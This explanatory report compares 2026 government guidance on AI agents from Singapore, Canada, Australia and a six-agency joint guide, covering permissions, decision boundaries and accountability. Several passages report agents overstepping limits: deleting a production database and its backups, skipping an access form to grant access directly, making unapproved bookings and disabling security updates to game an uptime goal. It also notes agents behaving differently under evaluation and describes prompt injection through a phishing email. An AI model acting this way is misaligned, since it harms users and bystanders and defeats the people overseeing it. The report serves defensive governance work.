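# Government guidance on agentic AI: decision boundaries, accountability, human checkpoints, recoverability and pause mechanisms

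## What an AI agent is and which governments have issued guidance

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps and acts through tools to reach a goal, with limited human supervision. A person gives it a task, such as arranging a meeting or sorting support tickets, and the agent works directly in the calendar or ticketing system. In the first half of 2026, several governments published guidance for deployers, the organisations that use agents, whether they built or bought them. The main texts are a framework from Singapore, a joint guide by six cyber security agencies from five countries, a guide for Canada's federal departments and an addendum to Australia's technical standard for AI in government. These texts recommend much the same measures: limits on what an agent may decide, a named person who is accountable for it, points at which staff approve its work, tests, a way to repair its mistakes,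 and a switch outside the agent that stops it. They differ in how much detail they give on these measures and in how much an agent should be allowed to do.

### From producing text to taking action

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for the federal public service, distinguishes agentic AI from generative AI by its ability to act. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, generative AI can describe a course of action, while agentic AI "can attempt to do it". When a system only generates text, a person has to take any action that follows.

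Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists the parts of an agent in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The central part is a model, usually a large language model of the kind that runs a chatbot. Instructions in ordinary language set its role and limits, and memory holds information from earlier exchanges or outside documents. A simple chatbot can have all of these parts. An agent also needs planning, which is the ability to output a series of steps towards a goal, and tools, which let it write to a database, control a device or make a payment. Common protocols standardise the messages between agents and tools. In the current version, IMDA also counts controls and logging among the core components.

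The model itself only produces text. When that text names a tool and the values to pass to it, the software around the model runs the tool and feeds the result back, and the model produces the next step. This loop continues until the task ends or something stops it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the government on digital policy and investment, describes the loop as a cycle of perceiving, reasoning and acting, in which feedback from each action informs the next decision.

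The deployer's instructions and the material an agent reads while working both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a web page, document or message, a technique called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the joint guide of the six agencies, gives the example of an agent that monitors an inbox and reads a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead it to download malware. A chatbot fooled in the same way would give a bad answer, and a person would still have to act on it.

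IMDA describes arrangements in which several agents share a task by working one after another, under a supervising agent, or side by side with handovers between them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that some systems can create sub-agents for parts of a job.

### Action-space and autonomy

The Government of Canada uses the example of scheduling a meeting to show how much agents vary in what they do without a person. At level 1 (assistive), software suggests free times, as ordinary calendar programs already do, and a person picks one and sends the invitations. At level 2 (semi-autonomous), the system proposes a time and drafts the invitation, then waits for approval. At level 3 (high autonomy), the user types "Schedule a meeting with Marc, Lisa, and Darren next week", and the system books it under permissions the user has delegated, logs its actions and notifies the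 user. At level 4 (adaptive autonomy), the system also monitors the participants' calendars afterwards, reschedules or proposes to reschedule within set constraints, and passes exceptions to a person.

The ladder combines two changes in the step from level 2 to level 3, where the system gains the power to send an invitation and no longer needs a person to approve it. Drawing on work by the World Economic Forum, IMDA separates these into action-space and autonomy. An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, set by its tools and its permissions on them. Its autonomy is the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

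An agent confined to a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot affect other systems, has a small action-space. Access to the organisation's own databases widens it, and access to outside services widens it again. At every stage, permission to write and modify counts for more than permission to read. Autonomy rises when a deployer replaces a detailed written procedure with an instruction to use judgment, or moves from approving every action to approving only critical ones, or to auditing after the fact. IMDA's illustration is an agent for software engineering:

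| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files, but needs approval to read any particular file | Browses the web and modifies files, with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault, but cannot write or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result independently |

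The distinction is useful because the two properties affect different parts of a risk. In IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope of an agent's actions and the ease of reversing them affect how bad an error would be. Autonomy affects how likely an error is, since an agent that picks every step is less predictable than one that follows a procedure. A deployer who wants an agent to choose its own steps can therefore offset some of the risk by giving it read-only access, though that still carries risk if the files are confidential.

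Computer-use agents fit the scheme badly. Their main tool is a whole computer and browser, so they can do anything a human user could do by clicking, scrolling and typing. Such an agent's list of tools may be one line long, and the deployer may learn almost nothing from it about the agent's action-space.

### Definitions that do not quite match

IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an AI agent. The Government of Canada's guide itself gives two definitions of agentic AI. Its main text includes systems "composed of one or multiple coordinated AI agents", but its glossary omits "one or", so only systems of multiple agents qualify. A department with a single agent that answers email is therefore running agentic AI under the main text's definition but not under the glossary's.

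This makes little practical difference, because the Secretariat addresses most of its advice on permissions, owners and logs to "AI agents", however many there are. But the same slip appears outside the glossary, where the Secretariat warns that agentic systems can greatly multiply risks compared with the use of a single agent, which makes more sense if agentic AI always involves several agents.

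The six agencies define agentic AI as having "one or more agents", and IMDA also accepts a single agent. DTA defines it as a class of co-ordinated agents or AI systems, then describes a software layer that co-ordinates "one or more" of them. DTA also says that many AI agents stop at predictions or recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with its own definition of an agent as software that selects and executes actions.

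The texts also differ in the technology they cover. IMDA and the six agencies concentrate on agents built on generative or language models, and IMDA notes that software agents following fixed rules are much older. Canada defines an agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment to achieve goals and can adapt to changing inputs. A department that read this definition literally would include much of that older automation. The body of all four texts best fits the inclusive reading, in which an agentic AI system is software made of one or more AI agents, with their tools, memory and controls.

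### The four documents

Singapore issued guidance first. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched IMDA's framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. It sets out risks and emerging good practice for any organisation that wants to deploy agents, including those that buy them from a vendor. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls the framework a "living document". IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again on 5 June. The revision added risks from the interaction of several agents, further factors for risk assessment and a set of company case studies.

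The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published the joint guide on 1 May 2026 with five partners: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency of the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and they treat agents mainly as a security problem. They advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is the most restrictive advice of the four. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) published a later edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI*, on 21 July, with a modification date of 10 September. Its wording differs slightly, recommending that organisations adopt agents "cautiously",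 but it keeps the restriction to low-risk tasks.

Canada published its guide in May 2026, reportedly on 22 May. The Treasury Board Secretariat wrote it for federal departments and agencies to extend its earlier guide on generative AI. It adds the principles of bounded autonomy and recoverability. Bounded autonomy means that agents run within tight, explicit limits, and recoverability is the ability to stop an agent and return to a safe state. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* (2026), a web page dated 2 October, still directs readers to guidance on working with AI agents.

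Australia's text is the most technical. The DTA (2026) announced the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* on 4 June for government agencies that design, deploy or operate agents. The addendum supplements an existing standard, which still applies in full. The DTA groups the new criteria by stage of a system's life, from design and data through evaluation and monitoring to decommissioning, and links each group to a failure it should prevent. For example, unclear approval points can let one error spread through a workflow.

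Other governments have also issued guidance, including the Gouvernement du Québec (2026), whose ministry for cyber security and digital affairs published a guide. None of these texts is legislation, although some of their readers have binding duties under other rules.

Canadian departments are intended readers of both their own government's guide and the joint one, and the two are hard to follow together. The Government of Canada suggests that agents might review incoming applications, check them against eligibility rules and retrieve the relevant files, while people make the decisions. Such files will usually hold personal information, so a department that followed the six agencies' advice to keep agents to non-sensitive tasks could do little of this.

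### The harms in view

IMDA names five kinds of harmful outcome. Erroneous actions are mistakes that take effect, such as flawed code or an appointment booked for the wrong date, which can damage a patient's health if the appointment is medical. Unauthorised actions fall outside the agent's permitted scope, such as skipping an approval that company policy requires. Biased or unfair actions occur when bias, a known fault of language models, affects vendor selection, grant payments or hiring. Data breaches include wrongly altering sensitive data as well as exposing it, and can happen without an attacker, since an agent may disclose a record it failed to recognise as sensitive. Disruption of connected systems ranges from flooding an outside service with requests to deleting the code that runs a live product.

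One small incident involved several of these at once. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Directorate cites the press report rather than an investigation of its own, so the technical cause remains unclear. The customer who lost a place had no part in, or control over, the arrangement between the user and the agent. The Directorate links the case to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated objective by a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intention. The joint guide gives the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a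 reboot.

Unlike IMDA, which groups risks by outcome, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners group them by source: excessive privileges, insecure design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, the structure of interconnected components, and unclear accountability. They use a hypothetical procurement case to show how these sources combine. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions, including those to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, the attacker's actions appear to come from a trusted agent, which delays detection.

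All of these risks are worse because an agent can act faster than anyone can check, and because an error in one step can carry into the next. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little stock. Systems with several agents can also have conflicts between them, such as when one agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another blocks them to protect revenue. IMDA adds that researchers are still studying how far such systems create new kinds of risk.

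The Government of Canada also describes a harm that develops more slowly. Employees under work pressure may begin to treat an agent's rankings as decisions, and as they get less practice at the task, they become slower to notice when something is wrong. MDDI attributes part of the problem to automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has performed well before.

### Canada's four conditions for considering an agent

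Not every task needs an agent. IMDA observes that a fixed, rule-based workflow serves some purposes better, and the six agencies suggest that an organisation might abolish a low-value process before it automates one. The Government of Canada turns this caution into a threshold. A department should consider agentic AI only when:

- it has clearly defined the outcomes it intends;
- it has made the decision boundaries explicit, that is, the limits on which decisions and actions the agent may take without a person;
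- it has defined accountability and designated who holds it;
- it can test, monitor and manage the risks across the system's life cycle.

Even the meeting scheduler would not pass without some more work. "A meeting next week" is a clear enough outcome, but the user has not decided whether the agent may move an existing appointment to make room, or who is responsible if it moves the wrong one. The department would also need to test the agent on difficult calendars before release and keep checking it afterwards.

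Requiring defined outcomes is in tension with one of the attractions of agents, their ability to accomplish underspecified objectives. The joint guide from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners lists this ability among the things that set agents apart from earlier language-model systems. A department can define the result and let the agent choose how to reach it, but this is safe only if the department also sets explicit limits on the means. In the uptime example, the goal was clear, and the agent met it by switching off security updates.

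The condition that an agent "can be tested" is even harder to meet in full. The six agencies warn that agents may behave differently under evaluation, and that unforeseen behaviour makes it difficult to assess security risks fully before deployment. Few agents would qualify if the condition required complete assurance in advance. The Secretariat also advises starting in a controlled environment and expanding gradually, so the condition makes more sense as a limit on scope, meaning that a department should give an agent only as much freedom as its tests and monitoring can cover.

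## Decision boundaries: what an agent may do

Deployers draw an agent's decision boundary, which marks what it may decide and do without a person, with four kinds of limit:

- on data: what the agent can read, and where it can send what it has read;
- on tools: which actions it can perform, and on which systems;
- on planning: how freely it may choose and order its own steps;
- on decisions: which questions only a person may settle, even if the agent has the information and tools to settle them.

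A system at Bank of Singapore, a private banking subsidiary of OCBC, shows how they fit together. In IMDA's published case study, agents read the tax filings, company reports and property documents that customers supply, and draft a memo on the source of each customer's wealth. Each agent has one narrow task, either extracting, drafting or checking. The agents run only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and none decides on credit, onboarding or risk. Staff review the work at set points and approve the final memo.

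A deployer needs several of these limits because each leaves gaps. An agent that may not decide a loan application can still leak the applicant's tax return. Reserving decisions for people also doesn't fix permissions that are too broad. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of such permissions: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

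### Bounded autonomy in Canada's guide

Under its principle of bounded autonomy, the Government of Canada asks departments to limit an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope before it starts work. Each agent should run at a labelled permission level, such as "read only" or "draft only", and its users should see a short, plain-language list of what it can and cannot do. They should also be able to tell easily whether the agent is suggesting an action or taking it. These labels help staff but don't restrain the agent, so an agent labelled "draft only" can still send email if the account it uses allows it.

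Departments should restrain agents through permissions, making them read-only by default where possible, which the guide defines as able to view and draft. An agent gets the ability to send, update or publish only for the specific step that needs it. For example, an agent that prepares a newsletter would collect material and write the text without the power to publish, which it would receive only for the last step. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a technical method for this, in which the organisation replaces permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete and work only for exact resources, operations and times. An attacker who took over the newsletter agent while it was still collecting material could not use it to publish. This method applies least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task requires, to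 time as well as scope.

The Government of Canada adds rate limits, which cap how often an agent can act, and data limits, which restrict what it can access, use or share. These limits are aimed at mistakes such as mass emails and bulk updates. A rate limit does not check whether an email is correct, so under a cap of 50 emails an hour, an agent can still send 50 wrong ones in the first hour. But the cap gives staff time to notice the mistake before the agent sends a thousand more.

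An agent with "read-only" access may still be able to make changes. In one of the guide's two case studies, an agent scans documents with read-only access but can also add tags, create alerts and route documents for review. The more important protection is that external sharing is off by default, because an agent that can read confidential files and send messages outside the organisation can do serious damage without altering any files.

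The guide therefore tells departments to decide what access to give an agent by analysing the harm that access could cause. It also presents narrow permissions as a way to start sooner, since a department can pilot a limited agent on real work and extend its permissions as confidence grows.

### Limits in the software and limits in the prompt

A deployer can instruct an agent not to delete records, or give it an account without permission to delete them. IMDA prefers the restricted account, and generally prefers deterministic limits, which give the same result every time. A prompt injection may override an instruction, but it cannot change the account's permissions. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA warns that agents may bypass or "forget" safeguards in a prompt. Such safeguards also tend to vary between users, while an organisation can define a system-level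 rule once and enforce it everywhere. If a task must follow a set sequence, it is likewise safer to build that sequence into the workflow than to describe it to the agent.

Agents can also cross a boundary without an attacker's help. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a contributed article in Biometric Update, describes a test of an agent that was supposed to file requests for access to company systems. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request form and tried to grant the access directly.

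IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which provides software for automotive businesses, encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent could get past its guardrails because it had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. If the company's explanation is right, the backups would have survived if the agent's account had not had permission to delete them.

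IMDA reports a stricter design at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and the maximum total of the bank transfer. A protected area of the hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that the credential does not allow. Salaries and bank details stay inside that area and the agent receives only reference codes, so a prompt injection cannot make it reveal the data. The maximum total stops a transfer that is too large, but does not ensure that a smaller one goes to the right people.

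Fixed rules work well for limiting accounts, tools and amounts of money, but badly for judging what a message means. No list of forbidden words captures every abusive or dangerous message. IMDA says that using a model to judge content can be the most effective safeguard where a risk is hard to define in advance, as with harmful content. These safeguards will sometimes be wrong, so IMDA advises deployers to add monitoring or human review wherever a limit is less reliable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend layers of protection, from rule-based filters to specialised machine learning, and suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy before they run. Because the second agent is also a model and can be wrong, it makes sense as an addition to access controls, not a replacement.

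### Mapping decisions before the agent runs

The Australian Government's addendum treats limits on an agent's planning and decisions as part of its design. Under Statement AGT.3, agencies must define the order of tasks, assign each agent to its own task and map the constraints on how it operates. They must also give each agent access only to the information and tools it requires, and prevent it from assigning access to itself. The addendum also recommends, but does not require, that agencies list the tools each agent needs and how it may use them, and map the agent's decision points.

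Suppose an agent checks grant applications for completeness. On a map of its decisions, one branch would send complete applications to an assessor, another would have the agent draft a request to the applicant for missing documents, and a third would send applications that fit no category to a named officer. Under the addendum, each decision point should have escalation protocols, human reviews and audit material, and the decision logic should include safeguards that prevent the agent from bypassing an approval.

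The division between "must" and "should" is a little odd, because an agency that has not listed the tools an agent needs will find it hard to show that it has limited the agent to those tools. The recommendation to identify "all conditional branches" is also a problem, because if an agency can list every branch in advance, an ordinary rule-based workflow may do the job instead of an agent. It seems more practical to map the points at which money moves or somebody gains or loses something, and to leave the agent some freedom between those points.

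The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend explicit control flows to limit an agent's planning. In a payment system, for example, the software might allow an agent to go from retrieving an invoice to matching it with an order or asking a person for help, but never directly to paying. The agent would still work out how to match the invoice.

They also advise organisations to combine clear objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules. For example, the agent that switched off security updates to maximise uptime would have had a rule against doing so. A rule that exists only in the prompt has all the weaknesses of a prompt, so the agencies also call for deny lists and constraints that agents cannot override. Even then, prohibitions cover only what somebody thought of. A list of permitted actions is safer because it also blocks actions nobody anticipated. It still needs maintenance,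 since an outdated list may permit actions that the task no longer requires.

The agencies also recommend that a central service verify identity and permission for every request, so that a withdrawn permission stops working by the next request. In one of the joint guide's scenarios, a customer support agent retrieves account information, and the system checks the agent's permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling component that the organisation had added without a thorough review. Because the old authorisation still stands, the agent can invoke sensitive account functions, and from there the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

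### Authority that comes from a person

When an agent acts on behalf of a user, IMDA's rule of thumb is that the user should not be able to give it greater permissions than they have themselves. Otherwise, the user could get around the organisation's access controls through the agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to the company's devices. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying records that the employee could not have deleted. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted component misuses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Either checking the employee's own permissions or narrowing the agent's write access would have prevented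 the deletion, since installing a patch does not require permission to delete firewall logs.

The user's permissions should be an upper limit, though, and most tasks need far less. FedScoop's opinion article *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* gives the example of an acquisition specialist who can open several document repositories. An agent that summarises documents from one of them may need to read one dataset, but it doesn't need to modify records or query other systems. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, goes further in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*. He would not want to give an agent his own privileges, because he considers today's models too immature without strong risk management.

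An action should therefore be within the agent's permissions, within those of the person who asked, and necessary for the task. A contributed article in Biometric Update gives the example of Emily, a hypothetical employee who asks an assistant for view access to a dashboard. The system confirms that she may request this access, and the agent shows her exactly what it will submit. Once she confirms, the agent may submit one request for that dashboard, and this authority expires if unused. Hidden instructions in a document might still cause the agent to try something else, but they could not give it the power to grant access.

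IMDA acknowledges that most existing systems use fixed, predefined permissions and struggle when an agent creates sub-agents or serves several people with different permissions. For instance, an agent that summarises a project for a whole team may draw on files that only half the team can open. Restricting it to files that everyone can open would be safest, but the summary might then omit what the project leader most needs to know.

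The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says many of these difficulties have troubled identity management for decades. It is now trying to adapt existing standards to agents, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, these would keep an agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable, and separate what it may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

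### The agent that closed tickets by accident

The Government of Canada's other case study shows how a boundary can fail even when the agent takes only permitted actions. An agent drafts replies to service requests and routes them to the right team. Its designers intended it only to draft. During a surge in requests, tickets start to close after the agent drafts replies, because some reply and routing actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a ticket as resolved. Some clients receive incomplete service, and employees have to reopen their cases.

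Limits on data would not have prevented this, since the agent has to read the tickets. A fixed procedure wouldn't have helped either, because the tickets would still have closed even if the agent had drafted and routed in the prescribed order. A rule that only employees may decide when a case is finished describes what the department wanted, but the agent could have followed its instructions without making that decision, and the ticketing system would still have closed the ticket.

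The remaining option is to limit the agent's tools, which works only if the department defines the limit by the tools' effects. A list that permits "reply" and "route" but not "close" would have failed, because the agent's actions could still trigger automatic closure. The department has to ensure that nothing the agent does can change a ticket's status, directly or through another system's rules. It could switch off automatic closure for the agent's actions, or give the agent a tool that saves a draft and triggers nothing else. Removing the agent's right to edit the status might not be enough, because the closing rule may run under the ticketing system's own account.

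In the guide's example of responsible use, the agent runs in "draft only" mode and cannot send final replies or change a ticket's status. If it tries to close a ticket, it pauses automatically and alerts the team. A surge then causes this agent to trigger closures too, and employees reopen the affected tickets. But if the agent had been unable to change a ticket's status, there should have been nothing to reopen. The limit evidently did not cover closures triggered as a side effect, and the team had to rely on the alert and the ability to reopen tickets. The guide says the measures "worked as intended", which is true of the detection and repair but hard to reconcile with the limit on ticket status.

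The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that owners use only components they fully understand, including the external effects and processes a component may trigger. Someone could have tested each of the service agent's permitted actions on a dummy ticket and checked what else changed. A rate limit would have reduced the damage by capping how many tickets closed before anyone noticed.

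### How Dayos sorts IT requests

Dayos, an automation company headquartered in Singapore, sets its agent's boundaries by type of request. In a case study published by IMDA, the company describes replacing its IT ticketing software with an agent that handles every internal request. Before launch, it scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores determined how much the agent may do.

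| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1: low severity, fully reversible** | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolves the ticket with the user's confirmation and no engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| **2: moderate severity, partly reversible** | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
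| **3: high severity, limited reversibility** | 10% | Live software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Dayos reports these figures itself. It also says the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences. The case study gives no error rates, so it shows how a company can set tiers but not how well they work.

Some of the sorting is debatable. Dayos places access requests in the lowest tier, as fully reversible, and permission changes in the highest. Granting an access request normally changes someone's permissions, so the company must distinguish the two in a way not described in the case study. It is also doubtful that access requests are fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds, but the person who had it may already have read or copied the files. If an impostor asks for a password reset, the user's confirmation doesn't protect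 the account, because the impostor is the one confirming.

Another weak point is that the agent judges each ticket's urgency and complexity before resolving it or passing it on, and an error could move a risky request into a tier with fewer checks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Dayos follows this advice in setting tiers by ticket type, but the protection also depends on the agent's permissions. A misclassified release request will fail if the agent's account cannot release software, but otherwise the tier is only an instruction and does not block the release.

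### Which tasks agents should do at all

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners limit agents to "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and say that organisations should never grant them broad or unrestricted access. IMDA instead asks organisations to weigh the likelihood and impact of harm, add limits and then decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. It does not rule out higher-risk or sensitive tasks, and its case studies include payroll, recruitment and private banking, all of which involve sensitive data. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of its examples, has five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick review, and the company will not enable the higher levels until software can enforce its policies while the agents run.

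The agencies argue for a ceiling because an organisation that wants to match autonomy to risk has to estimate the risk, and they consider the existing methods unreliable. They warn that gaps in the tests make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Attackers may also find combinations of tools that no assessor considered. A simple ceiling protects an organisation even when its assessment is wrong. It also reduces the influence of wishful thinking, since the people who score an agent's risks will often be the people who want to use it.

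The argument for IMDA's approach is that a task's sensitivity is a poor measure of its danger. Terminal 3's payroll is highly sensitive, but its agent has no access to salaries and cannot exceed a preset total. An agent that works only with public information could do more harm if it could publish anything on an official website. A rule that prohibits sensitive tasks also gives organisations less reason to improve their controls, because even excellent controls would not make those tasks permissible.

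In practice, the positions differ less than they seem to. The joint guide recommends expanding an agent's autonomy in stages and describes approval procedures for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were never involved in such actions. It also presents its caution as temporary, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. Because the guide sets no test for "low-risk", an organisation would have to assess the impact, likelihood and reversibility of the agent's actions, much as IMDA recommends.

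The remaining disagreement is mostly about sensitive data. IMDA can treat Bank of Singapore as a good example of bounded risk because the bank's agents only draft and people make all the decisions. Under the joint guide's advice, the bank should not use agents for this work, because customers' financial records are sensitive whoever makes the final decision. Human approval can catch a bad memo but cannot undo the leak of a tax return. The joint guide's argument is therefore stronger, unless the deployer can keep the sensitive data away from the agent, as Terminal 3 says it does.

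The Government of Canada is somewhere between the two. It advises departments to explore low-risk internal uses before higher-impact ones, and considers agents best suited in many cases to tightly scoped internal workflows where public servants make the final decisions. It does not exclude sensitive information.

### What tight limits cost

Restricting an agent to few tools, little data and a fixed procedure can make it less useful. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in IMDA's case studies, runs 26 internal agents across almost all of its functions and gives the system access to as much information as possible. The system can therefore warn engineers planning an upgrade that the marketing team has an event on the same day. Under strict least privilege, an engineering agent would not have access to the marketing calendar and could not give that warning. The company is more cautious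 with Howard, an agent that answers questions from outsiders. Howard uses a curated dataset, and employees vet incoming messages before it receives them, which adds to their work.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept the cost. For now, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

For many tasks, narrow permissions may make an agent only slightly less useful. Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company, told IMDA that its system cut the work of answering a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes at a financial institution in Hong Kong. The system searches past questionnaires, policies and evidence and writes answers, so it doesn't need permission to change anything else. The figure is the company's own, but it suggests that an agent with narrow permissions can still save a lot of time when the task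 is repetitive and its sources are known. The loss is greatest when the benefit comes from connections that nobody anticipated, as with the marketing event.

Limits can also make an agent more useful by reducing the supervision it needs. Rojas told MeriTalk's audience that cutbacks make it hard to keep a person involved at every step, and he sees restricted privileges and continuous monitoring as part of the answer. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection disagreed, saying that a human must always be in the loop. Like Rojas, Dayos accepts less supervision where an agent's role is limited. It lets its agent close 60 per cent of tickets without an engineer because it considers any mistake in that tier minor and reversible.

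People may remove limits that slow them down. In the joint guide's procurement scenario, the organisation gives its agent broad access "to reduce friction". A contributed article in Biometric Update describes a similar temptation to let an agent borrow a shared administrator account so that a demonstration works. Canada's rule of granting write access for one step at a time is particularly vulnerable to this, because staff will soon ask for permanent access if they have to wait a day for each temporary permission.

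## Designated accountability: who answers for an agent

Someone has to decide whether an agent gets the wider access that staff request, and someone has to answer for any harm it then causes. Canada, Australia and Singapore all assign these responsibilities to people or organisations, never to the agent, but they differ in how precisely a deployer must specify who holds them.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

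Responsibility for a task is the duty to carry it out. Accountability is the duty to answer for the outcome, by explaining it and making sure someone fixes any problems. Legal liability is an obligation that a court or tribunal can enforce, usually to pay compensation. For the agent that closed tickets by accident, an engineer was responsible for connecting it to the ticketing system. The agent's owner would have to explain the closures to clients and get the tickets reopened. If a client had lost money, any claim would normally be against the government, not either employee.

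A Canadian case shows that liability does not depend on a named owner. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused the refund.

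Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, without asking which employee had been in charge of the chatbot.

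The decision has limited weight. According to Lerners LLP's *It was my chatbot not me*, the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal also based its finding on negligence, so a company that had taken reasonable care over its chatbot's accuracy might have a defence. A commentary on the lawyer Barry Sookman's website, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

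The chatbot only gave information, and the law is less settled for agents that take actions. Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don't* (2026), an account of a discussion among company lawyers, cites Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over an AI shopping agent. In August 2026, a US appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction in that case, and it remains unclear whether the user or the agent is "accessing" a system. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees remaining gaps in liability, especially for the developers of AI models.

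### Canada's rules for owners

The Government of Canada has the most detailed rules on ownership. A department should name a role accountable for the agent's outcomes and for monitoring it, document an escalation path, appoint a delegate for absences and transitions, and train the people in these roles. A designated human owner always answers for the agent, including for what it does on its own within its approved permissions.

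The guide refers both to a role and to a human owner, and a department needs both. A role such as "manager of client services" remains when staff change, but a role alone leaves nobody to answer for the agent while the post is vacant. A named person can answer for it only until they change jobs. The delegate answers for the agent during any gap, and the department should review who is accountable whenever roles change.

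The owner is also accountable for any sub-agents the agent uses. Otherwise, an agent could pass part of a task to a sub-agent that exists for a few seconds and has no owner. The rule makes owners answer for software they may never have seen, so they have good reason to prevent an agent from creating sub-agents unless the logs will record what each one did.

When an agent's owner leaves their role, their department or the government, the department should pause, reassign or deactivate the agent as part of offboarding, unless it has explicitly transferred ownership to another designated person. This applies to personal agents as well as those that serve a whole program. Departments also need a clear way to pause or deactivate an agent when its ownership is unclear.

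Suppose an employee builds an agent that sorts a shared inbox, then moves to another department. The agent might go on sorting messages for years under instructions that nobody maintains. An offboarding rule that stops the agent when the employee leaves would prevent this, but messages will pile up if colleagues depend on it. It's better for a successor to take over the agent before the owner leaves. This is harder with personal agents, because the department may not know they exist.

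The guide's sentence about ultimate accountability refers to actions "within approved permissions", so a literal reader could argue that nobody is accountable when an agent exceeds them, which is when accountability matters most. Departments would do better to follow the broader duty to name someone accountable for the agent's outcomes, which applies whether or not the agent stays within its permissions.

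An agent's owner may also depend on systems that belong to someone else. In the ticket case, the owner may have had no control over the ticketing system's closing rule. The escalation path therefore has to reach the people who run connected systems as well as the owner's superiors.

### How Australia and Singapore divide the duties

Under Criterion AGT.1.1, the Australian Government requires agencies to assign tasks to agents and accountability to a person. For example, an agent may be responsible for checking an application, but a person must answer for any resulting decision. A chart of which agent does what is therefore not enough to show who is accountable.

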